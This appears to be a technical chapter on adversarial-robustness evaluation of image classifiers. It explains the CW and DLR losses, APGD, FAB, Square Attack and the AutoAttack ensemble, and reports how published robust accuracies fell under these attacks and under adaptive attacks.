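One alternative is the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. If the scores are (5, 3, 2, 1) and the first class is correct, the loss is 3 − 5 = −2. The CW loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whereas cross-entropy can be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. Suppose again that the first of three classes is correct. Probabilities of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) give a correct prediction with a cross-entropy of 1.08, while (0.45, 0.55, 0) gives a wrong prediction with a cross-entropy of 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore rank the first result higher. But the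 CW loss still depends on scale. Multiplying the scores by ten changes it from −2 to −20, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle cause masking with this loss too.

Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the CW loss by another difference between scores:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃),

where z_π₁ is the highest score of all and z_π₃ the third highest. For the scores (5, 3, 2, 1) the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = −2/3. For ten times those scores it is −(50 − 30)/(50 − 20), which is also −2/3. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing either, because both differences stay the same. Since the rescaled network has the same loss at every picture, it also has the same gradient.

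The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. The denominator also steers the search toward images where the runner-up class scores almost as high as the correct class and the third class scores well below both, so the decision is close to changing.

The loss needs at least three classes. The ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* had only two, so the attack used only the loss's numerator, which is the CW loss.

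An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong class t. Replacing the runner-up's score with z_t in the formula above would cause a problem when t is the third-ranked class. The numerator and denominator would then be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 wherever the attack moved. The targeted DLR loss avoids this with a different denominator:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2).

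For the scores (5, 3, 2, 1), the denominator is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The loss is −0.57 if the attacker targets the second class, −0.86 for the third and −1.14 for the fourth. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change these losses.

Croce and Hein ran the targeted attack once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and compared it with five restarts of the untargeted attack. The targeted attack reduced robust accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was 12.5 points, with robust accuracy at 35.93% under the targeted attack and 48.41% under the untargeted one. Part of the advantage may come from using nine runs instead of five, although the untargeted attack usually did better on MNIST with fewer runs.

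Later researchers have proposed other losses. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, object that the CW and DLR losses ignore most of the scores. They build on a method that keeps cross-entropy but first divides all the scores by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant. The scores (5, 3, 2, 1) and (50, 30, 20, 10) both become (2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5). The correct class then has a probability of 0.58, well below the level at which rounding does damage. Yu and colleagues calculate how much to rescale the result and report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, CW or DLR. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that an attack using its own "probability margin" loss is stronger than any other single attack it tested. In both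 cases, the researchers who proposed the loss also ran the comparison.

### APGD compared with PGD

Croce and Hein tested APGD on 43 published networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They compared it with PGD using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table compares APGD with the best of the six PGD versions on each network, then gives average robust accuracies for APGD and for the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4:

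| Loss | Networks on which APGD beat all six | Average accuracy under PGD | Average accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The first comparison is demanding because an evaluator would have to run all six PGD versions on a network to find the best one. APGD's margin in it is often small. On the network of Mądry and colleagues with cross-entropy, the best PGD version left 44.81% accuracy and APGD left 44.56%. A poor choice of step size makes a larger difference, as plain PGD with a step of 2ε left 46.46%. APGD's main advantage on such networks is that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size.

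Changing the loss made a larger difference on average. Average accuracy under APGD was 5.5 points lower with DLR than with cross-entropy, but a few networks with masked gradients account for much of that gap. One of them kept 85.58% accuracy under cross-entropy and about 0.5% under DLR, which alone lowers the average by two points. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, DLR was the weaker loss and left 46.03% accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a network masks its gradients therefore has reason to run both losses. The CW loss did about as well as DLR on most networks but had worse failures, leaving up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR and never more than 5 points less.

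APGD did worse than PGD mainly on networks where PGD worked best with a very large step of 2ε. On a defence by Zhang and Xu, for example, PGD with that step and cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 62.52%, while APGD reduced it only to 69.36%. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences distort the loss so badly that following the gradient in small steps helps little. PGD with huge steps then acts more like a random search loosely guided by the gradient, while APGD loses this advantage as it reduces its step size. Neither loss solves the problem for a classifier whose outputs jump abruptly as the image changes, which is partly why AutoAttack includes other algorithms.

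On six networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, APGD again did best most often, and the choice of loss made little difference.

### A version for ℓ1

The 2020 version of APGD covers only ℓ∞ and ℓ2. An ℓ1 attack has to set how many coordinates to change at each step, and the pixel range matters much more under ℓ1 than under the other norms. Croce and Hein designed ℓ1-APGD (2021) for the allowed set, which is the part of the ℓ1 ball that lies within the pixel range.

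ℓ1-APGD projects exactly onto this set instead of projecting onto the ball and then clipping. Take three coordinates (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), an ℓ1 radius of 0.4, and a step that would raise them by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Projecting onto the ball reduces the changes to 0.4, 0 and 0. Clipping the first coordinate at 1 then leaves a change of 0.1, which is only a quarter of the budget. The exact projection subtracts 0.05 from each of the three changes and caps the first at 0.1. The result is 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, which uses the whole budget.

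At each step, ℓ1-APGD selects the t coordinates with the largest gradients and moves each by η/t in the direction that raises the loss. Initially, t is a fifth of all coordinates, or 614 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the initial step size of η = ε = 12 moves each selected coordinate by about 0.02. Every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets t to two thirds of the number of coordinates changed in the best image so far. Near the end of a run, t averages around 2ε, or 24 coordinates, which is close to the number that Croce and Hein derived for the steepest possible step.

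The step size follows the same schedule. If t has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the attack has probably found roughly the right number of coordinates, so it divides the step by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If t has fallen further, the attack resets the step to ε and continues from the best picture, because steps that change fewer coordinates can reach new parts of the allowed set.

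The full attack also begins outside the allowed set, because the pictures with the highest loss probably lie on edges and corners that are slow to find from inside. It spends the first 30% of its iterations with a radius of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε. It projects the result of each phase onto the next, smaller set, and only pictures from the last phase count.

Croce and Hein compared ℓ1-APGD with seven other attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images and a radius of 12. Most of the gradient attacks ran for 100 iterations. With the cross-entropy loss, ℓ1-APGD reduced accuracy the most on 11 networks, and on six of those it beat the next best attack by more than 4 percentage points. A black-box attack did best on the remaining network, a defence with heavily masked gradients.

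The test also showed a drawback of fixing the number of coordinates in advance, because the best number varied between networks. Tramèr and Boneh's attack normally changes 1% of the coordinates per step. That was the best of five settings on most of the 12 networks, but 3% was best on three networks and 0.1% on one. Even with the best setting for each network, the attack beat ℓ1-APGD only on the masked defence.

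Several published ℓ1 robust accuracies were too high. Maini and colleagues had reported 53.0% for a network trained against attacks in several norms. Five restarts of ℓ1-APGD with cross-entropy loss and five with targeted DLR loss lowered this to 46.5%. The accuracy of a network by Xu and Yang fell from a reported 59.63% to 7.7%.

Researchers also use APGD to train networks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses it to generate the adversarial examples for each batch. Croce and Hein found that the choice of attack can determine whether ℓ1 adversarial training works. When they trained a network with ten steps of Tramèr and Boneh's attack, it remained robust to that attack, but its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD dropped to nearly zero around training iteration 4,000. They suspect that the training attack always changed a similar number of coordinates, so the network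 learned to resist only that kind of perturbation.

Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD avoided the collapse. The new network kept 59.7% accuracy under the worst result of five other ℓ1 attacks, 7.9 points more than any other network in the comparison. Its accuracy was slightly higher, 60.3%, against an ensemble that included ℓ1-APGD, and Croce and Hein think the network had probably overfitted a little to the attack used to train it.

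## The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs APGD with both losses, then the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. The four attacks always run in the same order, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, so evaluators don't have to tune anything for a new classifier.

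| Attack | Runs per picture | Length of a run | Queries if the picture survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 9 (one per target class) | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 (one per target class) | 100 iterations | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

A query is one pass through the network, either forward to compute its scores or backward to compute a gradient. APGD uses one of each per iteration. FAB uses two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes at the end of each run. Square Attack uses only forward passes.

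### The cost of a picture that survives

On a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat that no attack breaks, APGD first runs for 100 iterations to raise the cross-entropy loss, without targeting a particular wrong class. It then makes nine runs with the targeted DLR loss, one for each wrong class, such as "dog" or "truck". FAB makes nine more runs against the same classes, which brings the total to 1,900 iterations and 4,727 queries. Square Attack then uses its 5,000 queries, and the picture counts as robust after 9,727 queries in total. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the targeted APGD and FAB runs cover only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture.

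Measurements agree with this count. *Less is more* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) ran the ensemble on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the average number of queries per image. Under ℓ∞, the most robust network tested still classified 67.8% of the images correctly after the attacks. The average was 6,683 queries, of which FAB used 1,850 and Square Attack 3,393. Dividing these two figures by 0.678 gives about 2,729 and 5,004 queries per surviving image.

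The average number of queries is lower than 9,727 because the ensemble stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds on it. On a network with masked gradients, where the attacks succeeded on 86.5% of the images, the average was 1,818 queries. For the most robust network, the full ensemble took 41 minutes on one GPU, while the first attack alone took 74 seconds.

### FAB, step by step

APGD maximises a loss within a fixed radius. FAB instead follows the decision boundary, where the classifier's prediction changes, to get closer to the original image. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built FAB on an older attack, DeepFool, which stops at the first error and has no step to keep it near the original image.

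Let g(z) be the target class's score minus the correct class's score for a picture z. The value is negative while the correct class is ahead, and zero on the boundary between the two. Each iteration starts from the current picture x and has four steps:

1. **Linearise the boundary.** FAB replaces g with its straight-line approximation at x, which is g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), z − x⟩. The points where this equals zero form a flat surface (a hyperplane) that approximates the boundary near x.
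2. **Project onto it.** FAB finds the point on the hyperplane nearest to x, and the point nearest to the original picture x₀, both within the pixel range. Call the two movements δ and δ₀.
3. **Combine the two.** The next picture is (1 − α)(x + 1.05δ) + α(x₀ + 1.05δ₀), clipped to the pixel range. The factor 1.05 overshoots slightly, which helps to cross the true boundary.
4. **Step back.** If the classifier gets the new picture wrong, FAB stores it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards x₀ and continues from there.

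The weight α pulls the search towards the original image. It equals ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When x is close to the boundary, δ is short and α is small, so FAB stays near x, where its approximation is accurate. After the last iteration, FAB uses three forward passes to search the line between the best adversarial example and the original for an adversarial example closer to the original.

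The made-up classifier with three inputs shows how this works under ℓ∞. Its loss L can serve as the gap g, because the classifier is wrong whenever L is above zero. At the original input, L is −0.2020 and the gradient is (2, 0.2, −1). To reach the hyperplane, the first and third coordinates each move by t in the direction that raises L, while the middle one moves only 0.05 before it reaches the end of the pixel range. Solving 2t + 0.2 × 0.05 + t = 0.2020 gives t = 0.064, and the overshoot increases it to 0.0672.

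| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | L | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.5000 | 0.9500 | 0.2000 | −0.2020 | 0 |
| After iteration 1 | 0.5672 | 1.0000 | 0.1328 | −0.0029 | 0.0672 |
| After iteration 2 | 0.5680 | 0.9974 | 0.1320 | 0.0003 | 0.0680 |
| After stepping back | 0.5612 | 0.9927 | 0.1388 | −0.0190 | 0.0612 |
| After iteration 3 | 0.5670 | 0.9776 | 0.1330 | 0.0006 | 0.0670 |

The second iteration finds an adversarial example of size 0.0680, and the third finds one of size 0.0670. The smallest possible is 0.0667. PGD's adversarial example for the same input used the whole radius of 0.10.

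Because FAB measures the size of the change it needs, one run gives a result for every radius. In the example, it shows that the input isn't robust at 0.10, 0.08 or 0.067. PGD needs a new run for each radius. In Croce and Hein's test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, measuring robust accuracy at five radii took 31,900 seconds with 100 restarts of PGD under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts of FAB. AutoAttack doesn't benefit from this, because its other three attacks work at a single radius.

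FAB also has no step size, and the scale of the scores doesn't affect it. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies g and its gradient by the same factor, so the hyperplane doesn't move. On one CIFAR-10 defence with very large scores, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy and FAB left 0.3%. PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5% only after Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million and enlarged the step.

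Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five radii, the average robust accuracies with 100 restarts were:

| Norm | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.07% | 45.47% |
| ℓ2 | 44.94% | 35.57% |
| ℓ1 | 49.51% | 29.46% |

The ℓ1 gap is largely due to the weakness of the older ℓ1 version of PGD. In the ℓ1 comparison from the previous section, Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD lowered accuracy further than FAB on all 12 networks. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than FAB under ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

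### Square Attack, step by step

FAB still depends on the gradient pointing in a useful direction. Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that proposes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. The attack tries to lower the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. This is the CW loss with its sign reversed. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

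1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change every colour channel by +ε or −ε at random. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are particularly sensitive to such stripes.
2. Choose a random position for a square. For each colour channel, set the change throughout the square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Run the classifier and compute the margin.
4. Keep the square if the margin is lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier makes an error or the queries run out.

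Suppose the striped picture has scores of (5, 3, 2, 1) and the first class is correct, so the margin is 2. If a square changes the scores to (4.6, 3.2, 2, 1), the margin falls to 1.4 and the attack keeps the square. If the next square changes them to (4.7, 3.1, 2, 1), the margin rises to 1.6 and the attack discards that square.

Throughout the search, almost every coordinate of the perturbation sits at one of its two limits, except where that would push a pixel outside its valid range. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have that form. They chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small square patches.

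The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD's steps do, although the schedule doesn't respond to progress. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover about 80% of the picture, and the area halves at set points. On a 32-by-32-pixel picture this gives:

| From iteration | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the square, in pixels | 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

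Croce and Hein kept a square-size schedule meant for 10,000 queries but stopped after 5,000, so the attack never reaches the last two reductions, to squares with sides of 3 and 2 pixels.

The ℓ2 version of Square Attack can't change each coordinate independently, because all the changes share one budget. It picks two square windows at random, removes the changes in one and uses the freed budget in the other. The new pattern has two centres with opposite signs, which concentrates the change and gives it high contrast.

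Earlier black-box attacks often needed too many queries to be practical. On ImageNet, Square Attack used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous black-box ℓ∞ attack.

### Why the ensemble mixes these attacks

The two APGD attacks use different losses, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Cross-entropy works best on randomised defences. DLR handles networks whose large logits make cross-entropy fail. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification rather than maximising a loss, so it is less likely to fail on the same images as the APGD attacks.

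All three need useful gradients, which a defence by Xiao and colleagues doesn't provide because its outputs jump abruptly as the picture changes. The network classified 79.28% of unaltered pictures correctly. FAB didn't lower that accuracy at all, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%.

Even that last figure was too high, because accuracy fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 of the images. The standard budget of one run and 5,000 queries can therefore miss many adversarial examples on a network where the gradient attacks do badly.

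### Why APGD and FAB use target classes

An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class and tends to move towards whichever currently looks closest, while a targeted attack works towards one class throughout a run. Any error counts as a success even in a targeted run, so a run aimed at "dog" succeeds if the classifier answers "truck".

One reason for using targets is that it reduces computation. At every iteration, untargeted FAB compares the boundaries with all the wrong classes, so it computes the gradient of every class's score. This is manageable with ten classes, but ImageNet requires 1,000 gradients per image. Targeted FAB computes only the gradient of the difference between two scores, however many classes there are.

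Targeted attacks also broke more pictures. In tests by Croce and Hein, targeted APGD did better than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks. Targeted FAB did better on 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 networks on which both versions ran, tied on two and did worse on one. FAB's gains were less than one percentage point on 22 of the 29 networks, and the largest was 4.71 points.

On MNIST, targeted FAB was weaker than the untargeted version on eight of nine networks. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted versions because Square Attack was stronger than either attack on MNIST.

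The first release of AutoAttack used the untargeted versions. It switched to the targeted versions in August 2020, according to the notes in Croce and Hein's code repository, *AutoAttack* (2020). The paper's introduction still mentions five restarts for each gradient attack, which is probably left over from the earlier version. Results from the first half of 2020 may therefore come from a different ensemble with the same name.

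### The other versions

A larger version, AutoAttack+, runs both untargeted and targeted attacks. It gives untargeted APGD five restarts with each loss and untargeted FAB another five, and it keeps the targeted attacks and Square Attack. With 100 iterations per run, it makes about 13,000 queries for a picture that survives every attack, a third more than the standard version. This count treats each of untargeted FAB's gradient calculations as one query, although each covers all the classes.

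The version for randomised defences runs only untargeted APGD, once with each loss. A randomised classifier can return a different gradient each time, so at each iteration APGD computes the gradient 20 times for the same image and uses the average. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique as Expectation over Transformation. Two runs of 100 iterations, with 20 gradients per iteration, come to about 8,000 queries.

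Croce and Hein left FAB out for randomised defences because it produces images very close to the decision boundary, where slight randomness can restore the correct answer. One randomised network kept 63.07% accuracy under FAB and 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy suits these defences because it keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class after the first error, which makes further errors more likely. For their own tests, Croce and Hein also adapted Square Attack to keep a square only if it lowered the margin on average over 20 forward passes. The repository's version for randomised defences doesn't include this adapted attack.

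Even with averaged gradients, AutoAttack decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single evaluation of the classifier, so one chance misclassification can end the search. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point this out in *AutoAttackFix* and modify the code to account for the classifier's randomness when selecting adversarial examples.

The ℓ1 version followed in March 2021. It runs ℓ1-APGD five times with each of two losses, and keeps the nine targeted runs of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack. An image that survives every attack again takes 9,727 queries, because the standard version also makes ten APGD runs. Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack because clipping to the pixel range works badly under ℓ1. Their adapted attack triples the size of each proposed change and then projects the image exactly onto the allowed set. It lowered accuracy more than two other black-box attacks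 did on all 12 networks they tested.

### Using the code

An "individual" option runs every attack on the full test set, so evaluators also get a separate accuracy for each attack. A "custom" option lets them choose the attacks and the number of restarts. For classifiers with fewer than ten classes, evaluators have to change the standard settings because there aren't nine wrong classes to target.

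The code is written for classifiers that output raw scores, not probabilities, and for pixel values between 0 and 1. Since September 2021, it has run automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. A completed run therefore doesn't show that the evaluation was adequate, and evaluators should report any warnings along with the accuracy. The repository's rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are out of date, and its notes direct readers to RobustBench.

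Each run of AutoAttack uses one norm (ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1) and one radius. All four attacks search the same threat model, so AutoAttack is an attack ensemble and doesn't measure robustness to a union of norms. Measuring union accuracy over all three norms requires running AutoAttack three times and combining the results image by image. If every run covers the full test set, an image that resists all three takes 29,181 queries in total.

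## How far AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy, and what it misses

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and compared the results with the robust accuracies their designers had reported. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of them. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. One MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

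The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 52.84%, while their own attack had lowered it to 52.81%. Their attack ran a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes about 72,000 queries for an image that survives, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

The published figures were also a poor guide to which defences worked best. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The two with the highest published accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, ranked 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Both were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, whose published accuracy was 47.04%.

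All of these published figures predate AutoAttack. The drops therefore show how well researchers tested their defences before 2020, but give little information about evaluations that have used AutoAttack from the start.

### Why the figures fell

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show where the drops came from. Mądry and colleagues trained theirs with standard adversarial training, Wang and Zhang with a variant of it, and Pang and colleagues with a new loss function. Xiao and colleagues' network is the one from the previous section whose outputs jump abruptly.

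| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

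One cause of the drops is that an attack can fail on a network that another attack breaks easily. On the network of Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy leaves 89.48% accuracy, while targeted APGD and FAB reduce it to 0%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the same defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found a likely reason. The network's highest score tends to be near 0 and its other scores near −200. This gap makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but FAB and the DLR loss in targeted APGD don't depend on the scale of the scores. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, FAB is the attack that fails.

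The other cause is that attacks of similar strength can succeed on different images. Targeted APGD and FAB leave Wang and Zhang's network with almost the same accuracy, 29.73% and 29.10%, but all four attacks together lower it to 26.93%. In the test set of 10,000 images, the network still classified 2,973 correctly under targeted APGD, but it misclassified 280 of those under at least one other attack.

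Outright failures in the published evaluations explain much more of the drop than combining attacks does. Wang and Zhang's network scored 40 points below its published robust accuracy, and FAB alone accounts for 37.8 of those points. Combining the attacks lowered accuracy by another 2.2 points, the largest such reduction among the 49 networks. The median reduction was 0.02 points.

An evaluator who knew in advance which attack would work best could therefore have run only that one and lost little, but the best attack varied between networks. Targeted APGD came first or tied for first on 35 networks, Square Attack came first on nine (eight of them for MNIST), and FAB came first on five. APGD with cross-entropy never came first.

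Relying on the wrong attack could greatly overstate a network's robustness. For each attack, Croce and Hein reported the largest gap in robust accuracy between it and the best single attack on the same network. The gap was under 12 points for targeted APGD, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. The figure for Square Attack should be higher, because their appendix includes a network that kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted APGD. Targeted APGD is the safest choice for an evaluator who can run only one of the four. It found lower robust accuracy than the published evaluation on 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack.

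Some published figures were too high simply because the designers stopped the search too early. An earlier defence by Pang and colleagues combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong classes. The designers attacked it with ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps can move a coordinate by at most ε, which is half the width of the allowed interval. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01:

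| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with the designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors | 5% |
| Several more runs of that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Running PGD for more than 250 iterations didn't help, so the last few points of the drop in robust accuracy depended on restarts and a new method. AutoAttack also reduced this defence's robust accuracy to zero, at the larger radius of 0.02 and without tuning.

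### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein also tested six randomised networks, three of them at two radii, using untargeted APGD with averaged gradients and, where practical, their adapted Square Attack. The combined accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests. It was more than 10 points lower in seven and more than 25 points lower in three. Four of the results at radius 8/255 were:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Combined | Published |
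|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble by Wang and colleagues | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% | 51.48% |
| ME-Net | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 40.8% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 52.8% |
| JEM-10, by Grathwohl and colleagues | 11.69% | 15.88% | 9.92% | 47.6% |

ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the reconstruction. Its designers tested it with several attacks and many restarts but still overestimated its robustness, which Tramèr and colleagues traced to the gradients. Each step of the designers' main attack followed a gradient computed for one random choice of deleted pixels, although the network would delete different pixels the next time. Restarts don't fix this because they compute gradients the same way. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the attack, accuracy was 35% for the standard version of ME-Net and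 50% for the adversarially trained one.

Averaging each gradient over 40 random choices lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. The same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy after adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the attack used in training was too weak for the network to learn much from it.

Repeated runs can also make a randomised classifier look less robust than it is, because keeping the worst result counts chance errors as adversarial examples. For example, a classifier by Li and colleagues draws random numbers for every prediction. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by randomly changing MNIST pictures, and its accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand tries. They then noticed that it also misclassified unaltered pictures 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the original picture until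 the classifier made a mistake.

The classifier of Li and colleagues also had a real weakness. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the one part of its score that differed much between classes, using ten times as many random draws as the classifier normally uses and averaging the results. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the altered pictures still fooled the classifier when it drew new random numbers.

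### Defences that process the picture at test time

ME-Net is one of a group of defences that try to clean an image before classifying it. If x is the image, p the cleaning step and f the classifier, the defence computes f(p(x)). An attack designed for f alone often fails because p removes the adversarial perturbation. The attacker has to attack p and f together, which requires a gradient through p or a substitute for one.

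That gradient is sometimes easy to get. Bafna and colleagues proposed an ℓ0 defence that repeatedly compresses an image to its main frequency components. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against attackers who change up to 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. They tested the defence on adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier. Tramèr and colleagues found that every step of the compression had a usable gradient, so they ran a standard attack on the whole system. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

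Other cleaning steps have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues usually work around this by using the real step to compute the network's output and a simpler substitute to compute the gradient. If the step changes the picture only slightly, for example, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. Someone has to choose the substitute for each defence and check that it is close enough, which a fixed set of attacks can't do.

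Computing time is another obstacle. One version of ME-Net takes about a second to reconstruct an image. The standard AutoAttack makes 7,827 forward passes for an image that survives every attack, so testing it would take more than two hours, even without averaging over the randomness.

A detector by Hu and colleagues rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if PGD needs too many steps to change the predicted class. To evade it, an adversarial example must be both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then searched for a blend of it and the original image that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

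Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors, because its attacks are designed only to cause a wrong answer and can be easy to detect. Attacks that maximise a loss tend to produce unusually confident predictions, while attacks such as FAB stop close to the decision boundary, where noise can undo them. Roth and colleagues built a detector that checks for both signs, and claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. To evade it, Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. After they also averaged over the detector's noise, every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught none.

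Croce and colleagues keep many of these defences off the RobustBench leaderboard. A network can enter only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its output is deterministic and it runs no optimisation while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. They accept that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if such a test appears. The leaderboard's figures are therefore evidence of AutoAttack's accuracy only on the kinds of network it handles best.

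### Adaptive attacks

The attacks on ME-Net and the detectors are adaptive. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks against 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and showed that all 13 were less robust than claimed. Most of the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Almost all of them acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

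AutoAttack had also been run on four of the 13. Tramèr and colleagues say that it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. The published results for the four allow a rough comparison:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| Pang and colleagues, new loss function | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, several networks | 0.00% | 0% |
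| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams sometimes used different networks or radii. AutoAttack did as well as the adaptive attacks on both defences by Pang and colleagues. Each approach did better on one version of ME-Net. AutoAttack's one clear failure was on the defence by Xiao and colleagues.

Each layer of that defence keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs survive, making the classifier's scores jump. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient describes only a tiny area around the picture and not what lies beyond the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random perturbations of the picture at each of 100 steps, a total of two million perturbed copies per picture, or about 200 times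 AutoAttack's query count. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a network whose designers had reported 50.0%.

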